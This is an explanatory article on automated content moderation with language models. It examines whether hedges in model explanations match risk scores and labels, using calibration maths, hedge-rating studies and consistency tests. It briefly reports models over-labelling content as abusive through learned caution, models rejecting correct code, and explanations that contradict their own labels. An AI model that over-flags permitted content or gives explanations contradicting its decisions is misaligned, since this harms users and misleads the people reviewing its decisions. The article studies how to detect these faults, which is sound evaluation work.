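# Do a language model's words match its scores? Verbal uncertainty, labels and risk scores in automated moderation

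## What a moderation model reports, and when its words and score disagree

Content moderation means deciding which posts, messages and accounts on an online service break its rules, and what to do about them. Platforms have long used software for part of this work. According to OpenAI's *Introducing gpt-oss-safeguard* (2025), a traditional classifier infers the rules only from thousands of examples that people have marked as safe or unsafe. A large language model, the kind of system behind chatbots, can read the written policy, apply it to a case and write out its reasons. *Large Language Models in the Abuse Detection Pipeline* (Kath, Badhe and colleagues, 2026) describes four uses for such models: labelling training examples for other systems, detecting abuse, supporting human reviewers and appeals, and auditing past decisions.

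Suppose users report an account for coordinated abuse, meaning it joined an organised campaign against one person. The platform sends the account's recent posts and the relevant policy to a language model. The model returns the label "violates", a risk score of 0.7 and one sentence of explanation: "There is no clear evidence that this account coordinated with others, though the pattern of its posts may suggest it." The platform's software removes every account that scores above 0.6, so it removes this one. The case is invented, but the format of the model's output is not unusual.

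The label is the category the model assigns to the item. The risk score is the number the system compares with a threshold, and what it measures depends on the instructions. The explanation is the text that gives the model's reasons, and hedges are phrases in it that weaken a claim, such as "may" or "no clear evidence". A mismatch occurs when the explanation, read by itself, supports a different label, score range or action from the one the model gave. Someone who saw only the sentence about this account would probably leave the account up or escalate it (send it to a human reviewer).

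Stated confidence is a number or level the model gives for how sure it is of its answer, such as "confidence: high". A language model writes in small units called tokens, and before each one it assigns a probability to every token that could come next. The token probability, which doesn't appear in the text, is the probability assigned to the word or digit that gives the answer.

The 0.7 could have come about in two ways, and the record looks the same in both cases. The model may have written the digits because the prompt asked for a score, or the software may have reported the token probability of "violates". If the model wrote the digits, they have a token probability too, but it measures how strongly the model favoured "7" over "6" or "8", not how likely the account is to have broken the rule.

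No published study appears to compare the hedges in free-text explanations with the risk scores from the same moderation outputs. The evidence has to come partly from moderation studies that cover only one of the two, and partly from other tasks, such as question answering.

### Output formats

The simplest output is a label alone. OpenAI's *User guide for gpt-oss-safeguard*, written with ROOST, a non-profit that builds open safety tools, shows a prompt that instructs the model to return a single character, 0 or 1. OpenAI recommends this format where speed matters more than knowing the reason for the label. A longer variant adds the rule that the content broke. A label always depends on the policy in use. *SingGuard* (2026) describes a model that returns a safe or unsafe verdict with the rule that triggered it, and notes that a risk the active policy does not cover may still be labelled "safe".

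Other models return only a score. *Shieldstral* (2026) is the technical report on a small classifier from the French company Mistral AI. The operator puts a yes/no question about the content, such as whether it promotes violence, and the software reads the raw values, or logits, that the model gives to "yes" and "no" as its next token. It then computes

score = exp(z_yes) / (exp(z_yes) + exp(z_no)).

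With logits of 1.85 for "yes" and 1.00 for "no", the score is 0.70. Shieldstral's developers count any score of 0.5 or higher as a violation, though Mistral AI's *Introducing Shieldstral* says operators can also set their own threshold or rank items by score. Ponak, Hunsberger and Jonak (2026), in *Welcoming Musubi's PolicyLM, and a Guide to Choosing Open Safety Models*, describe an emerging family of "decision models" that return scores for predefined answers and write no response. Zentropi's *Meet CoPE-B-S1* (2026), a vendor's announcement of one such model, says it generates no output tokens. Such a model produces no words that could disagree with its score, but it also cannot tell a reviewer that the evidence was weak.

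A moderation model can also return both a label and a score. The guard model in *SafeAtlas-VL* (2026) returns one of five labels and a continuous risk score, and its developers choose the threshold using validation data, which are labelled examples set aside for this purpose.

The third common format combines a label with written reasoning, and gpt-oss-safeguard is a well-documented example. OpenAI released it in October 2025 as two models that anyone may download and run. The developer supplies a policy and a piece of content. The model works through the policy in a reasoning channel, then answers in a separate output channel, in the form the developer requested. The fullest form in OpenAI's guide contains a violation flag, a policy category, the rules that apply, a stated confidence of "high" and a one-sentence rationale. It has no numerical risk score. A platform that wants one must either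 ask for it in the prompt, where the wording of the request matters, or calculate it from token probabilities.

A reader could take either this model's long reasoning or its short rationale as the explanation for its decision. For the rationale, OpenAI advises developers to have the model decide first and then justify the decision briefly. Neither text is guaranteed to show how the model reached its decision. OpenAI's *Performance and baseline evaluations of gpt-oss-safeguard-120b and gpt-oss-safeguard-20b* (2025) warns that the reasoning can contain hallucinated content, including language that does not reflect the developer's policy. The labels can also be wrong. In an internal test that gave the models several policies at once and counted an item as correct only if every label matched, the larger model got 46.3% of items right.

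*YuFeng-XGuard* (2026), from a team at Alibaba, describes a model that returns all the outputs of the invented case. The model's first token is a risk category, and the probability of that token serves as the score. The operator sets a threshold for each category. If the operator wants an explanation, the model goes on to justify the category it has named. In their tests, the developers used a threshold of 0.5 for users' prompts and 0.8 for chatbots' responses. With the 0.8 threshold, the system lets through a response that the model assigns to a harmful category with probability 0.7, even though any explanation would argue that the response is harmful. The training objective has no term that ties the wording of the explanation to the size of the score.

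### Four quantities in one number

A risk score between 0 and 1 is not necessarily a probability, even though it looks like one. *On Calibration of LLM-Based Guard Models for Reliable Content Moderation* (Liu, Huang and colleagues, 2024) tested nine guard models, which screen what users send to a chatbot and what it answers. The paper left out the commercial moderation services that developers use over the internet because, it says, their scores cannot simply be read as probabilities. A risk score can represent at least four different quantities.

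Likelihood is the chance that an account coordinated with others. Severity is how much harm the violation would do if it were real, and it can be high even when the likelihood is low.

Evidence strength, meaning how much the available material supports any conclusion about the item, is harder to separate from likelihood. If 70% of the reports for coordinated abuse in a queue turn out to be right, a model given only the fact that an account was reported should put the likelihood at 0.7. A model given four hundred messages from another account, some damning and some exculpatory, may also arrive at 0.7. One leaked group chat would probably shift the first estimate a long way and the second much less, because the second is based on more evidence.

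A score could also measure disagreement, meaning how far people would divide over the label if they all saw the same material. Kath and colleagues cite a 2022 study by Hartvigsen in which annotators agreed only moderately about statements that were mostly toxic by implication, and a 2024 study by Yao in which annotators' psychological traits shifted what they marked as harmful. On this reading, 0.7 would mean that seven reviewers in ten would choose "violates". That proportion depends on the reviewers and the rule as much as on the account, and it need not track the risk of a wrong decision.

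Confidence and severity are easy to mix up, as OpenAI's guide shows. The upper levels of the scale in its sample spam policy are named "Medium Confidence", "Strong Confidence" and "Maximum Severity", so the scale switches from measuring how sure the model is to measuring harm. Under the policy, the model should also lower the severity by one level if a case is unclear. Taken literally, this moves a case of malicious spam from "Maximum Severity" to "Strong Confidence" because it is unclear. Anyone who later reads the level without the content can't tell whether it refers to confidence or severity.

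### Three readings of the case

The removed account's score and sentence may contradict each other. If the instructions define the score as the likelihood of a violation, then 0.7 means that coordination is more likely than not, yet the sentence gives hardly any evidence for it. The score may be too high or the sentence too cautious, and the record does not show which. But if 70% of such reports turn out to be correct, the score and the sentence may both be right, and the fault lies in the explanation, which leaves out that rate even though it is the main reason for the score.

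Or the score may describe a severe but unlikely harm. Say the model puts the likelihood at 0.2, but an organised campaign could drive its target offline or worse, and the model raises the score to 0.7 on that account. The sentence is then about evidence and the number is mostly about harm, so they do not conflict. The damage comes at the threshold. Let p be the likelihood of a violation. If removing an innocent account costs W and missing a real campaign costs M, removal has the lower expected cost when

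p > W / (W + M).

A threshold of 0.6 fits a platform that considers a wrongful removal 1.5 times as bad as a missed campaign. If the platform considers a missed campaign four times as bad as a wrongful removal, the threshold should be 0.2. Severity therefore belongs in the threshold. If the score already includes severity but the threshold was set for likelihoods, the platform can remove accounts at a likelihood of 0.2 when it meant to require 0.6. If it has also lowered the threshold because the harm is severe, it counts severity twice.

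The remaining reading is that the score is precautionary and reflects a policy of flagging content when in doubt. Operators can ask for this. Shieldstral's training instructions come in strict, moderate and lenient versions, and one of the strict ones includes the instruction to "flag borderline cases". A high score beside a doubtful sentence would then be the result of following instructions. But a model can also be cautious without being instructed to be. Kath and colleagues report a 2025 study by Zhang which found that LLaMA-2-Chat and GPT-3.5 labelled too much content as abusive. Zhang attributes this to safety training that encouraged them to err on the side of caution. Flan-T5 and OPT-IML, which had a different kind of training, labelled too little content as abusive. All of these models are old now, so the finding is a reason to test a current model, but it can't be used to predict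 whether that model will flag too much or too little.

Each of the three readings calls for a different fix, and you can't tell from a single record which one is right. To find out, you need the instructions that produced the score and many scored items whose true status is known.

### Calibration and ranking

If the score is supposed to be a likelihood, the natural test is calibration, the agreement between stated probabilities and observed frequencies. Of 200 accounts that score 0.7, about 140 should turn out to have broken the rules. If only 90 have, the observed frequency is 45% and the score overstates the risk. Calibration describes groups of accounts, so finding that the account in the running case is innocent wouldn't by itself show that the score is miscalibrated. About 30% of accounts that score 0.7 should be innocent.

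Liu and colleagues define calibration slightly differently, in terms of the label. They call a model calibrated if, among all the answers it gives a probability p of being correct, a share p is correct. When there are only two possible labels, the two definitions are compatible, because a risk score of 0.2 with the label "does not violate" means a probability of 0.8 that the label is correct.

Expected calibration error, or ECE, condenses the comparison into one figure. The tester sorts the items into groups, or bins, by score, takes the gap in each bin between the average score and the observed share of violations, and averages the gaps, weighting each bin by its size:

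ECE = Σ (items in bin / all items) × |observed share − average score|.

Here is the calculation for 100 invented accounts.

| Average score | Accounts | Violations | Observed share | Gap | Weighted gap |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.9 | 50 | 35 | 0.70 | 0.20 | 0.10 |
| 0.7 | 30 | 18 | 0.60 | 0.10 | 0.03 |
| 0.2 | 20 | 4 | 0.20 | 0.00 | 0.00 |

The ECE is 13%, and Liu and colleagues treat anything above 10% as poor. The result holds only for the platform that supplied the accounts. Zentropi points out that no classifier can be calibrated for every platform, because each has a different distribution of data.

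A score can have a low ECE and still fail to distinguish violations from innocent items. If 30 of 100 accounts are violations and the model gives all 100 a score of 0.3, the ECE is zero, but the score doesn't rank the violations above the rest. The usual measure of ranking is AUROC, the area under the receiver operating characteristic curve. The curve plots the share of violations the system catches against the share of innocent items it wrongly flags as the threshold falls. The area equals the chance that a randomly chosen violation scores higher than a randomly chosen innocent item, with ties counting as half. A value of 1 means perfect separation, and 0.5 is no better than chance.

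If a model gives three violating accounts scores of 0.9, 0.7 and 0.4, and two innocent accounts scores of 0.7 and 0.2, there are six pairs of one violating and one innocent account. The violating account scores higher in four pairs, the two tie in one, and the innocent account scores higher in one (0.7 against 0.4). Counting the tie as half, the AUROC is 4.5 / 6 = 0.75. Halving every score leaves the AUROC at 0.75 because the order does not change, but no account then reaches the removal threshold of 0.6.

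Whether AUROC or ECE matters more depends on how the platform uses the score. ROOST suggests that continuous scores can feed queues for human review while yes/no decisions drive automatic enforcement. A queue mainly needs the right order, so AUROC is more relevant. For automatic removal at 0.6, calibration matters more, because about 60% of the items scored near 0.6 should be violations. Severity scores can only be checked against a separate judgement of harm, not against the frequency of violations. Neither ECE nor AUROC measures the explanation, so a model could do well on both and still write "no clear evidence" beside every 0.7.

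## Reading the uncertainty in an explanation

To compare an explanation with a score, you first have to judge how much doubt the explanation expresses. Counting words like "maybe" is unreliable, because a model can express serious doubt without them and can also use them in an answer it would give every time.

### Forms of hedging

The easiest hedges to find are single words and short phrases. *Can Large Language Models Express Uncertainty Like Human?* (Tao, Yeh and colleagues, 2025) lists kinds that occur in academic writing, including modal verbs such as "might", verbs such as "appear", adverbs such as "probably", reporting verbs such as "claims" and impersonal phrases such as "it can be argued that". A moderation model might write that a post "appears to target one person", or that other users "claim" an account is automated. The verb "claim" is easy to overlook, but it attributes the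 accusation to the users who filed the reports.

A statement that evidence is missing needs no probability word. "There is no clear evidence of coordination" is also ambiguous, because the model may have had material that would reveal coordination and found none, or it may never have had that material. In the running case, the platform sent only the account's own posts, so the model could not have seen private messages between accounts, and we can infer little from their absence about whether the account is innocent.

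Models also express uncertainty by citing context, as in "whether this is harassment depends on how the two users know each other". *Epistemic Integrity in Large Language Models* (Ghafouri, Mohammadzadeh et al., 2024) gives a long example from misinformation classification, the task closest to moderation among the studies discussed here. A model had to judge the claim that insured Floridians pay about $2,000 per hospital stay to cover the uninsured. Its explanation lists varying hospital charges, insurance terms and public programmes, notes the lack of data behind the figure, and concludes that the claim oversimplifies. Much of the doubt comes from these complications, which a search for hedge words would miss.

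Explanations often contain no hedge at all. *Anthropomimetic Uncertainty* (Ulmer, Lorson and colleagues, 2025) describes a March 2025 test in which the Columbia Journalism Review asked chatbots to identify news articles from excerpts. ChatGPT was wrong 67% of the time, hedged in 7.5% of its responses and never declined to answer. The chatbots are now old and the task wasn't moderation, but the result is a reason not to treat unhedged prose as a sign of strong evidence.

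How much a model hedges also depends on the roles set in the prompt. Ulmer and colleagues put the same 250 trivia questions to six commercial models and varied those roles. In a neutral setting, most models either expressed no uncertainty or expressed it in only one form, words or numbers. When the models played a citizen addressing a monarch, they almost always expressed uncertainty, often in both forms. A moderation prompt that casts the model as a junior analyst reporting to a senior one might change the hedges even when the evidence stays the same.

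### The item or the judgement

"This account may be coordinated" expresses uncertainty about the account, while "I am not certain that this account is coordinated" expresses uncertainty about the model's own judgement. The two often occur together, but a model can have one without the other. If 70% of similar reports of coordination turn out to be right, the model can be quite sure that "may well be coordinated" is the correct description. It can also find a post plainly threatening and still doubt that it has understood the slang.

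When the label is "does not violate", 60% confidence in the judgement converts to a risk of 0.4. A hedge about the account, such as "may be coordinated", needs no conversion because it points towards a violation whatever the label.

Ulmer and colleagues describe the same contrast for numbers, between "It is 60% certain" and "I am 60% certain". They cite a 2016 study by Løhre and Teigen in which people found the impersonal form more trustworthy and the personal form more agreeable and engaging. An operator who rewrites a prompt to remove "I" from the explanations may therefore make them more persuasive without making them more accurate.

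An explanation can also be worded firmly without giving a firm verdict, as when a model states with complete assurance that it lacks the evidence to decide. To account for this, Ghafouri and colleagues had GPT-4 sort explanations into those asserting that a statement was true, those asserting that it was false, and those asserting neither. They checked the sorting against human labels for 100 samples, drawn most heavily from the middle of the certainty scale, where undecided explanations were most likely. GPT-4 agreed with the human labels on 86.7% of them, with a Cohen's kappa (a measure that corrects for chance agreement) of 0.75. For moderation, the equivalent groups would be "violates", "does not violate" and "cannot tell", and it makes sense to assign them before measuring how assertive the text is.

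### From text to number

To convert an explanation's verbal uncertainty into a number, you extract its conclusion about the item, mark the hedges that apply to that conclusion, and map them to a value between 0 and 1. The mapping can come from a list of words that people have rated, a small model trained for the purpose (a mapper), or a second large language model that rates the hedges.

A word list takes the least work to use, and anyone can check it. *Teaching Language Models to Faithfully Express their Uncertainty* (2025) takes its values from a 2022 meta-analysis by Vogel and colleagues, which gives average probabilities for 35 expressions from "impossible" to "definite". *Reinforcement Learning with Metacognitive Feedback Elicits Faithful Uncertainty Expression in LLMs* (2026) combines ratings from two human studies and sorts the hedges into bins 0.05 wide. Both papers use their lists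 to choose words for a level of confidence the researchers have already estimated, but you can also use such a list to convert the words in an explanation into a level of confidence.

The list doesn't help with phrases it doesn't contain, such as "no clear evidence". It also has no rule for combining hedges, so it can't be used to determine whether "may possibly suggest" is weaker than "may". Yeh, Dong and colleagues (2026), in *Retrieval-Augmented Linguistic Calibration*, criticise word-by-word conversion because several cues can occur in one statement and interact with each other and with the context.

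Tao and colleagues built a mapper to avoid relying on fixed lists. They gave four models, including GPT-5 and Claude Sonnet 4, 200 factual questions with the correct answers, and had them word each answer at five levels of confidence, from high down to a refusal. The models hedged on instruction, so their hedges did not come from real doubt. Workers on Amazon Mechanical Turk then rated how confident 10,000 of the sentences sounded on a scale from 0 to 100, with five ratings per sentence.

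| Wording | Ratings | Average |
|---|---|---|
| "I'm positive that ..." | 90, 85, 95, 88, 92 | 90 |
| Plain statement without a hedge | 80, 70, 75, 85, 78 | 78 |
| "I would say ..." | 60, 65, 55, 70, 62 | 62 |
| "If I recall correctly, it might have been ..." | 50, 55, 60, 45, 65 | 55 |
| "I cannot confirm ..." | 30, 40, 35, 25, 45 | 35 |

The plain statement scored 78 out of 100, so a converter that gives every unhedged sentence a value of 1 would overstate the confidence these raters perceived. The raters had instructions to give refusals a 0, but they evidently didn't read the "cannot confirm" sentence as a refusal.

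For the test set, Tao and colleagues dropped every rating more than one standard deviation from the average that reliable workers gave at that level of confidence. They kept the 1,622 sentences that still had at least three ratings. The mapper is a small language model, DistilRoBERTa, with a final layer that returns one number. They trained one version on the human ratings of sentences that had failed the screening, and another on the confidence levels the models had been asked to express. They report mean squared errors for their comparison with GPT-5 as a rater. The table gives the square roots, which are in points on the 100-point scale.

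| Method | Typical error | Cost of one benchmark run | Time |
|---|---|---|---|
| Mapper trained on human ratings | 7 points | near zero | 1.3 seconds |
| Mapper trained on intended levels | 9 points | near zero | 1.3 seconds |
| GPT-5, short prompt | 14 points | $0.53 | 678 seconds |
| GPT-5, prompt that scores each assertion | 17 points | $3.12 | 638 seconds |

The mapper's advantage is real, but these results probably overstate it. The screening removed much of the disagreement between raters, which makes the remaining averages easier to predict. The better version of the mapper had also learned from ratings in the same survey, while the short GPT-5 prompt contained no rated examples. Every sentence answered a factual question, and 988 of the 1,622 came from the "moderate" level. An explanation that compares several posts with a policy is quite different from these sentences, so an operator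 should have people rate a few hundred real explanations before trusting any of these error figures.

A second model acting as a rater is more flexible, since it can read a whole explanation and you can tell it what to look for, but a flawed prompt can make its scores wrong. The prompt for scoring each assertion, which Tao and colleagues took from earlier work, has the rater give 1.0 to an answer that avoids the question, because such an answer asserts nothing doubtful. The human raters were told to give these answers 0. Only 11 sentences in the test set came from the refusal level, but a 100-point error on each would account for about a quarter of that prompt's mean squared error. The error could be much larger in moderation, where "cannot be determined" is a common and often correct conclusion.

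Ghafouri and colleagues trained models to measure linguistic assertiveness, meaning how strongly and confidently a text presents its case. Fourteen coders scored 800 texts from 0 to 10, including newspaper comments, Reddit arguments, scientific findings and model-written fact-checks. In the original comparison, a version of GPT-4o fine-tuned (trained further) on these scores did best, with less than half the mean squared error of earlier methods. In a later round, a fine-tuned Llama model with 11 billion parameters did better on kinds of text it had not seen in training. A platform that can't send user content to an outside company can run a Llama model on its own machines.

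In a survey, 467 people in the United States then rated explanations of true/false verdicts on political claims. Each explanation had three versions: the original, a more assertive rewrite and a less assertive one. The rater's scores had a rank correlation of 0.59 with the human scores across all versions, but only 0.05 among the less assertive versions. The scores separated hedged explanations from assertive ones but did not show which of the hedged ones people found more hedged. A tester needs that finer distinction when most explanations in a queue contain some doubt.

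The survey also found a correlation of only 0.05 between the model's certainty and the rater's assertiveness scores. This is partly because rewriting an explanation changes its tone but not its certainty score. The correlation was 0.14 for the explanations that weren't rewritten and 0.3 for the larger set of political claims. An appendix treats certainty as the probability that a claim is true, so a confident verdict of "false" has a score near 0. If the correlations used the same scale, a firmly worded "false" would wrongly count as a mismatch.

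### The running case in numbers

The model's explanation for the removed account read, "There is no clear evidence that this account coordinated with others, though the pattern of its posts may suggest it." The claim to be scored is that the account coordinated with others. The explanation flatly states that clear evidence is missing and weakly suggests that coordination took place, but neither part is a hedge about the model's own judgement.

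With a word list, you would probably treat "may" as "possible" and assign it 0.42, the average probability people give "possible" in research that Ulmer and colleagues summarise. But "no clear evidence" isn't on the list, so half of the sentence doesn't affect the result.

You can estimate the mapper's answer without running it by looking at similar sentences that people have rated. "I cannot confirm" averaged 35 in the examples above, and "it might have been" after "if I recall correctly" averaged 55. The instructions to workers gave 30 as the right score for "It might have been" with no introduction. These figures suggest a value between 0.30 and 0.55, but they are only a rough guide because the rated sentences were about dates and other facts.

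Suppose a second model scores each assertion in the explanation separately, giving 0.9 to the flat statement that clear evidence is missing and 0.4 to the suggestion of coordination. If the software averages the two, it gets 0.65, which seems to match the risk score of 0.7. The match is accidental, because the 0.9 measures how firmly the first model denied having clear evidence. A better prompt names the claim: "Judging only by this text, how likely is it that the account coordinated with others?" It should also allow the answer "cannot tell".

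On any sensible reading the sentence comes out below the removal threshold of 0.6, though not by a wide margin at the upper end.

### The confidence behind a marker

Word lists, mappers and raters estimate how certain a reader would think the text sounds, not the model's confidence when it wrote "may". A model could use "perhaps" in an unusual but consistent way, and an operator could then build a table matching the model's hedging words to the levels of confidence they indicate.

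Liu and Cohan (2026), in *Can LLMs Use Linguistic Uncertainty Markers to Reliably Reflect Intrinsic Confidence?*, tested this possibility on 13 models and 11 datasets. For each sentence in a model's answer, they drew further answers to the same question and counted how many contradicted the sentence. The model's confidence in the sentence is the share that did not. Averaging over all the sentences that contain a given hedge, or marker, gives what they call its marker internal confidence:

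marker internal confidence = average of (1 − contradicting answers / all further answers).

Suppose a model writes "possibly" in its answers to three questions. It then answers each question ten more times, and two, four and three of those answers contradict the original. The confidence values are 0.8, 0.6 and 0.7, so "possibly" has an average, or marker internal confidence, of 0.7 for this model and this task. This figure measures how stable the model's answers are, and stable answers can still be wrong.

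Within one task, the values were fairly accurate. When Liu and Cohan estimated them on one part of a dataset and applied them to another, the average error ranged from 0.08 to 0.16, depending on the model. Across tasks, it rose to between 0.12 and 0.29, and for GPT-5 it rose from 0.11 to 0.26. Even the smaller errors call for some caution, because a table that gave every marker the same value would also have a low error if most of a model's confidence values were close together.

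The markers' values were close together. Within a dataset, their standard deviation was between 8% and 29% of the average, depending on the model. For GPT-5 it was 16%, so if the average were 0.8, a typical marker would be within about 0.13 of it. The values in a human-rated list, however, cover almost the whole range from 0 to 1. If you use the human list to interpret such a model's hedges, you will infer large differences in confidence between words that the model uses at nearly the same level of confidence.

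The order of the markers looked more stable. For 11 of the 13 models, the average rank correlation between datasets was at least 0.68, where 1 would mean an identical order. But much of this agreement arose because Liu and Cohan counted the absence of a hedge as a marker. Without that marker, the correlation fell from 0.86 to 0.39 for Gemini 2.5 Flash and from 0.88 to 0.27 for Qwen3-32B, though it stayed the same for the small Qwen3-1.7B. For most models, whether they hedged at all was a more dependable signal across tasks than which hedge they used.

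A fixed table for converting a model's words into confidence levels is unlikely to be reliable, because the same word can stand for different levels in different tasks. For several models, the same word stood for higher confidence on datasets where the model was more accurate. "Likely" might therefore reflect more confidence when a model reviews obvious spam than when it reviews alleged coordination. An operator who wants such a table should estimate it from the model's own outputs on the relevant queue, and again whenever the model or the policy changes. A few broad levels are more realistic than twenty fine ones, since Liu and Cohan found that the larger models' markers formed several clusters of confidence, even though the clusters lay within a narrow range.

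None of the 11 datasets directly tests moderation explanations. The researchers also told the models to use at most one marker per sentence and discarded sentences with more than one, so they might well have discarded the sentence from the running case.

Hedges can also be a poor guide to whether an answer is right. Tao and colleagues used their mapper to score hedges in answers to SimpleQA, a set of short factual questions, and measured how well the scores separated correct answers from wrong ones. Under an ordinary prompt, the AUROC was 0.50 for GPT-5, no better than chance, and 0.62 for Claude Sonnet 4. When the models were prompted to hedge if uncertain, it rose to 0.82 for Claude Sonnet 4 but only to 0.53 for GPT-5. These models date from 2025, and newer ones may differ. Readers should check the prompt before interpreting hedges, because they can infer little from the absence of doubt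 in an explanation if the model was never asked to express it there.

### How people read the same word

A human-rated list is the right kind of tool for predicting what a moderator will understand, but its averages hide a lot of disagreement. Ulmer and colleagues cite studies from 1990 and 2022 in which people interpreted and used "possible" for probabilities anywhere between 17% and 89%, with an average of 42%. The running case's removal threshold of 60% lies well inside that range, so one moderator could read "possible" as above the threshold and another as below it.

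Readers also interpret the same word differently depending on the event it describes. Ulmer and colleagues describe research from 1986 in which people took probability expressions to mean a higher likelihood for common events than for rare ones. Other studies found that severity also affects interpretation. People read "possible" as more likely when it referred to deafness than to insomnia, although the two conditions were equally prevalent in the experiment. If moderators do the same, they will read "possibly part of a coordinated campaign" as a stronger claim than "possibly a duplicate post", even when the model uses both for the same likelihood. They will then be mixing severity with likelihood, as a badly defined risk score does.

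Each person tends to use probability words consistently, so a moderator who works with the same colleague for a year can learn what that colleague means by "probably". Liu and Cohan's results suggest that this works less well with a model, particularly one that handles several kinds of case.

Tao and colleagues acknowledge that averaging the ratings is a simplification, since "I believe the answer is apple" could reasonably be read as either 30% or 70% confidence. Yeh and colleagues therefore represent the confidence a statement conveys as a spread of readings, using a Beta distribution, a standard curve for values between 0 and 1. Its two parameters, α and β, give the average reading, α / (α + β), and their sum shows how closely readers agree. Beta(4, 6) and Beta(40, 60) both have an average of 0.4, but their standard deviations are about 0.15 and 0.05. With only the average, the two statements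 would look the same, even though readers disagree far more about the first.

The distributions in their word list come from language models acting as readers, with three passes per model, so the spread shows how much those models disagree and may not match the spread among people. A platform could collect its own distributions by asking several moderators to read the same sample of explanations, with the labels and scores hidden, and write down how likely each violation seems. For a sentence like the one in the running case, the readings might average 0.4 and range from 0.2 to 0.7. With that range, the average would be a poor predictor of how any one moderator will handle the case.

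## Checking the explanation's conclusion against the label

An explanation is easier to compare with the label than with the score, because readers can usually tell whether a text argues for or against a violation but have trouble telling whether "may suggest" means 30% or 60%. The tester hides the label, has a rater infer it from the explanation alone, and counts how often the rater's answer matches the model's label.

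### The hidden-label test

The test borrows an idea from *Leakage-Adjusted Simulatability* (2020), which calls a model simulatable to the extent that an observer can predict its outputs. A platform could run it like this:

1. Draw a random sample of decisions for each label. Hide the label, the score and the content itself from the rater.
2. Delete any words in the explanation that merely announce the label, such as "this post therefore violates the policy".
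3. Give the rater, who may be a person or a second language model, the remaining text and the definitions of all the labels. Ask which label the text supports, and allow the answer "cannot tell".
4. Compare the answers with the model's labels. If they match, the explanation supports the label. If they differ, it contradicts the label. If the rater cannot tell, it is undecided.
5. If the rater is a model, have people code some of the same explanations without seeing its answers, and measure the agreement for each of the three results.

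The rater must not see the post, because they may judge it instead of the explanation. An explanation that states the label causes a similar problem, known as label leakage. *Limitations of Automated Simulatability* (2026) tested an "explanation" that only named the predicted class, and it beat every real explanation method in the anonymised version of the test.

The definitions in step 3 prevent a different error. *Prioritizing the Best* (2026), a study of reasoning about images, checked an automatic consistency judge by hand and found that it wrongly reported inconsistencies when the answer was only a letter and the text discussed the option behind that letter. A moderation model that returns "1" or a rule number creates the same risk. The judge also had trouble with responses that began with one answer and switched to another with little comment. An explanation that starts with "this looks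 like a threat" and then identifies a song lyric could mislead a rater in the same way.

Step 5 needs enough failures to be informative. *AutoRubric* (2025), another study of reasoning about images, checked 100 of its judge's results by hand. It reported a recall above 85% (the share of real inconsistencies the judge caught) and a precision above 90% (the share of its alarms that were real). Precision falls when inconsistencies are rare. Suppose 200 of 10,000 explanations contradict their labels, and a rater catches 85% of them but wrongly flags 1% of the others. It raises 170 correct alarms and 98 false ones, so its precision is 63%.

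### Toxicity explanations in SMARTER

The closest moderation result comes from *SMARTER* (Nghiem, Sachdeva and Daumé, 2025). The researchers trained two small open models, a Llama and a T5, to explain and then label posts in three English hate-speech tasks. GPT-4o-mini then classified each explanation as entailing (supporting) the predicted label, contradicting it, neutral because it was vague or unrelated, or undefined because the label or the text was missing. It classified between 96.4% and 99.6% of the explanations as entailing their label, depending on the model, the task and the training. One of the researchers independently coded 150 random samples and agreed with GPT-4o-mini at a Cohen's kappa of 0.92.

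GPT-4o-mini could see the label, and many of the explanations end by naming it anyway. A rater who saw only the reasons might well find less support for the label. The kappa is also based on very few failures, since a failure rate of 3% gives only four or five in a random sample of 150. If the researcher had found seven failures and GPT-4o-mini had found six of the same seven, with no other disagreement, kappa would be 0.92. The check shows that GPT-4o-mini recognises ordinary, consistent explanations, but gives little evidence of how many contradictions it misses. A better validation sample would include many suspected failures.

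The published failures are easy to recognise. In one, Llama wrote that a post used a word for gay people to demean them and that this met the definition of hate speech, but then concluded that the post was "Normal" and gave it that label. In another, T5 first called a post "Not Hate" and gave reasons, but ended by writing that the post did not meet the criteria for "Not Hate". In a third, Llama called a post sarcastic mockery, which fits the category "Irony", but labelled it "Threatening".

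The rater would have found no contradiction in the explanation of the "Normal" post if it had relied on Llama's final sentence, because the conflict is between that sentence and the reasons given. It would also have missed the third case if it could choose only between "violates" and "does not violate", because that dataset counts both irony and threats as hate. A platform that warns users for irony and bans them for threats needs to compare the exact categories.

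In a million decisions, a remainder of 4% is 40,000 explanations that do not support their label, though not all of them would be contradictions. The table applies some of the SMARTER rates to a million decisions. "Cross-trained" means the model had further training on explanations written by the other model.

| Model and task | Contradictions | Label or text missing | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Llama, HateXplain, cross-trained | 36,000 | 0 | 36,000 |
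| T5, HateXplain, cross-trained | 15,000 | 18,000 | 33,000 |
| Llama, Implicit Hate | 4,000 | 15,000 | 19,000 |
| T5, Implicit Hate | 4,000 | 0 | 4,000 |

A simple format check can find missing labels and texts, but a rater has to identify the contradictions. The number of contradictions varies ninefold between these rows, so a platform can't rely on a rate measured on someone else's model.

Nghiem and colleagues also compared the explanations that had passed with the official definition of the label, and found that between 0.9% and 3.6% contradicted it. These explanations back the label the model gave, but they rely on a reading of the rule that the policy does not support.

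### Unclear and contradictory reasons in code review

In code review, as in moderation, a model receives a written requirement and an item, and decides whether the item complies. Jin and Chen (2026), in *Are LLMs Reliable Code Reviewers?*, gave five models a correct and a faulty version of each program from three benchmarks. In one prompt, they asked for a yes/no verdict with reasons. In a longer one, they asked for a verdict, then for reasons and a corrected program if the verdict was "no". They had GPT-4o classify each rationale as consistent with its verdict, contradicting it or unclear, and instructed it not to judge the code itself.

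The table gives the number of contradictory and unclear rationales for two of the models, with approximate shares of all the programs.

| Model and prompt | HumanEval (328 programs) | MBPP (about 1,050) | QuixBugs (80) |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o, reasons | 11 (3%) | 10 (1%) | 3 (4%) |
| GPT-4o, reasons and fix | 17 (5%) | 17 (2%) | 5 (6%) |
| Gemini 2.0 Flash, reasons | 44 (13%) | 141 (13%) | 0 (0%) |
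| Gemini 2.0 Flash, reasons and fix | 23 (7%) | 97 (9%) | 8 (10%) |

Some of the variation between benchmarks comes from their size. MBPP has about thirteen times as many programs as QuixBugs. On QuixBugs, a single rationale moves the rate by more than a percentage point. The tasks also differ, and Jin and Chen suggest that MBPP's diversity made some models' justifications less stable.

The effect of the prompt depends on the kind of contradiction a model tends to produce. Of GPT-4o's 61 contradictions, 93% were rejections with a rationale that supported the code. The longer prompt also made GPT-4o reject more correct programs. It rejected 73% of those in HumanEval, compared with 26% when it gave only a verdict. Each wrongful rejection requires a justification for a fault that isn't there, which is probably why more of the justifications failed to support the verdict. In 88% of Gemini's 147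 contradictions, it accepted the code while describing defects. The longer prompt doesn't require reasons after a "yes", which may be why Gemini's count fell on the two larger benchmarks.

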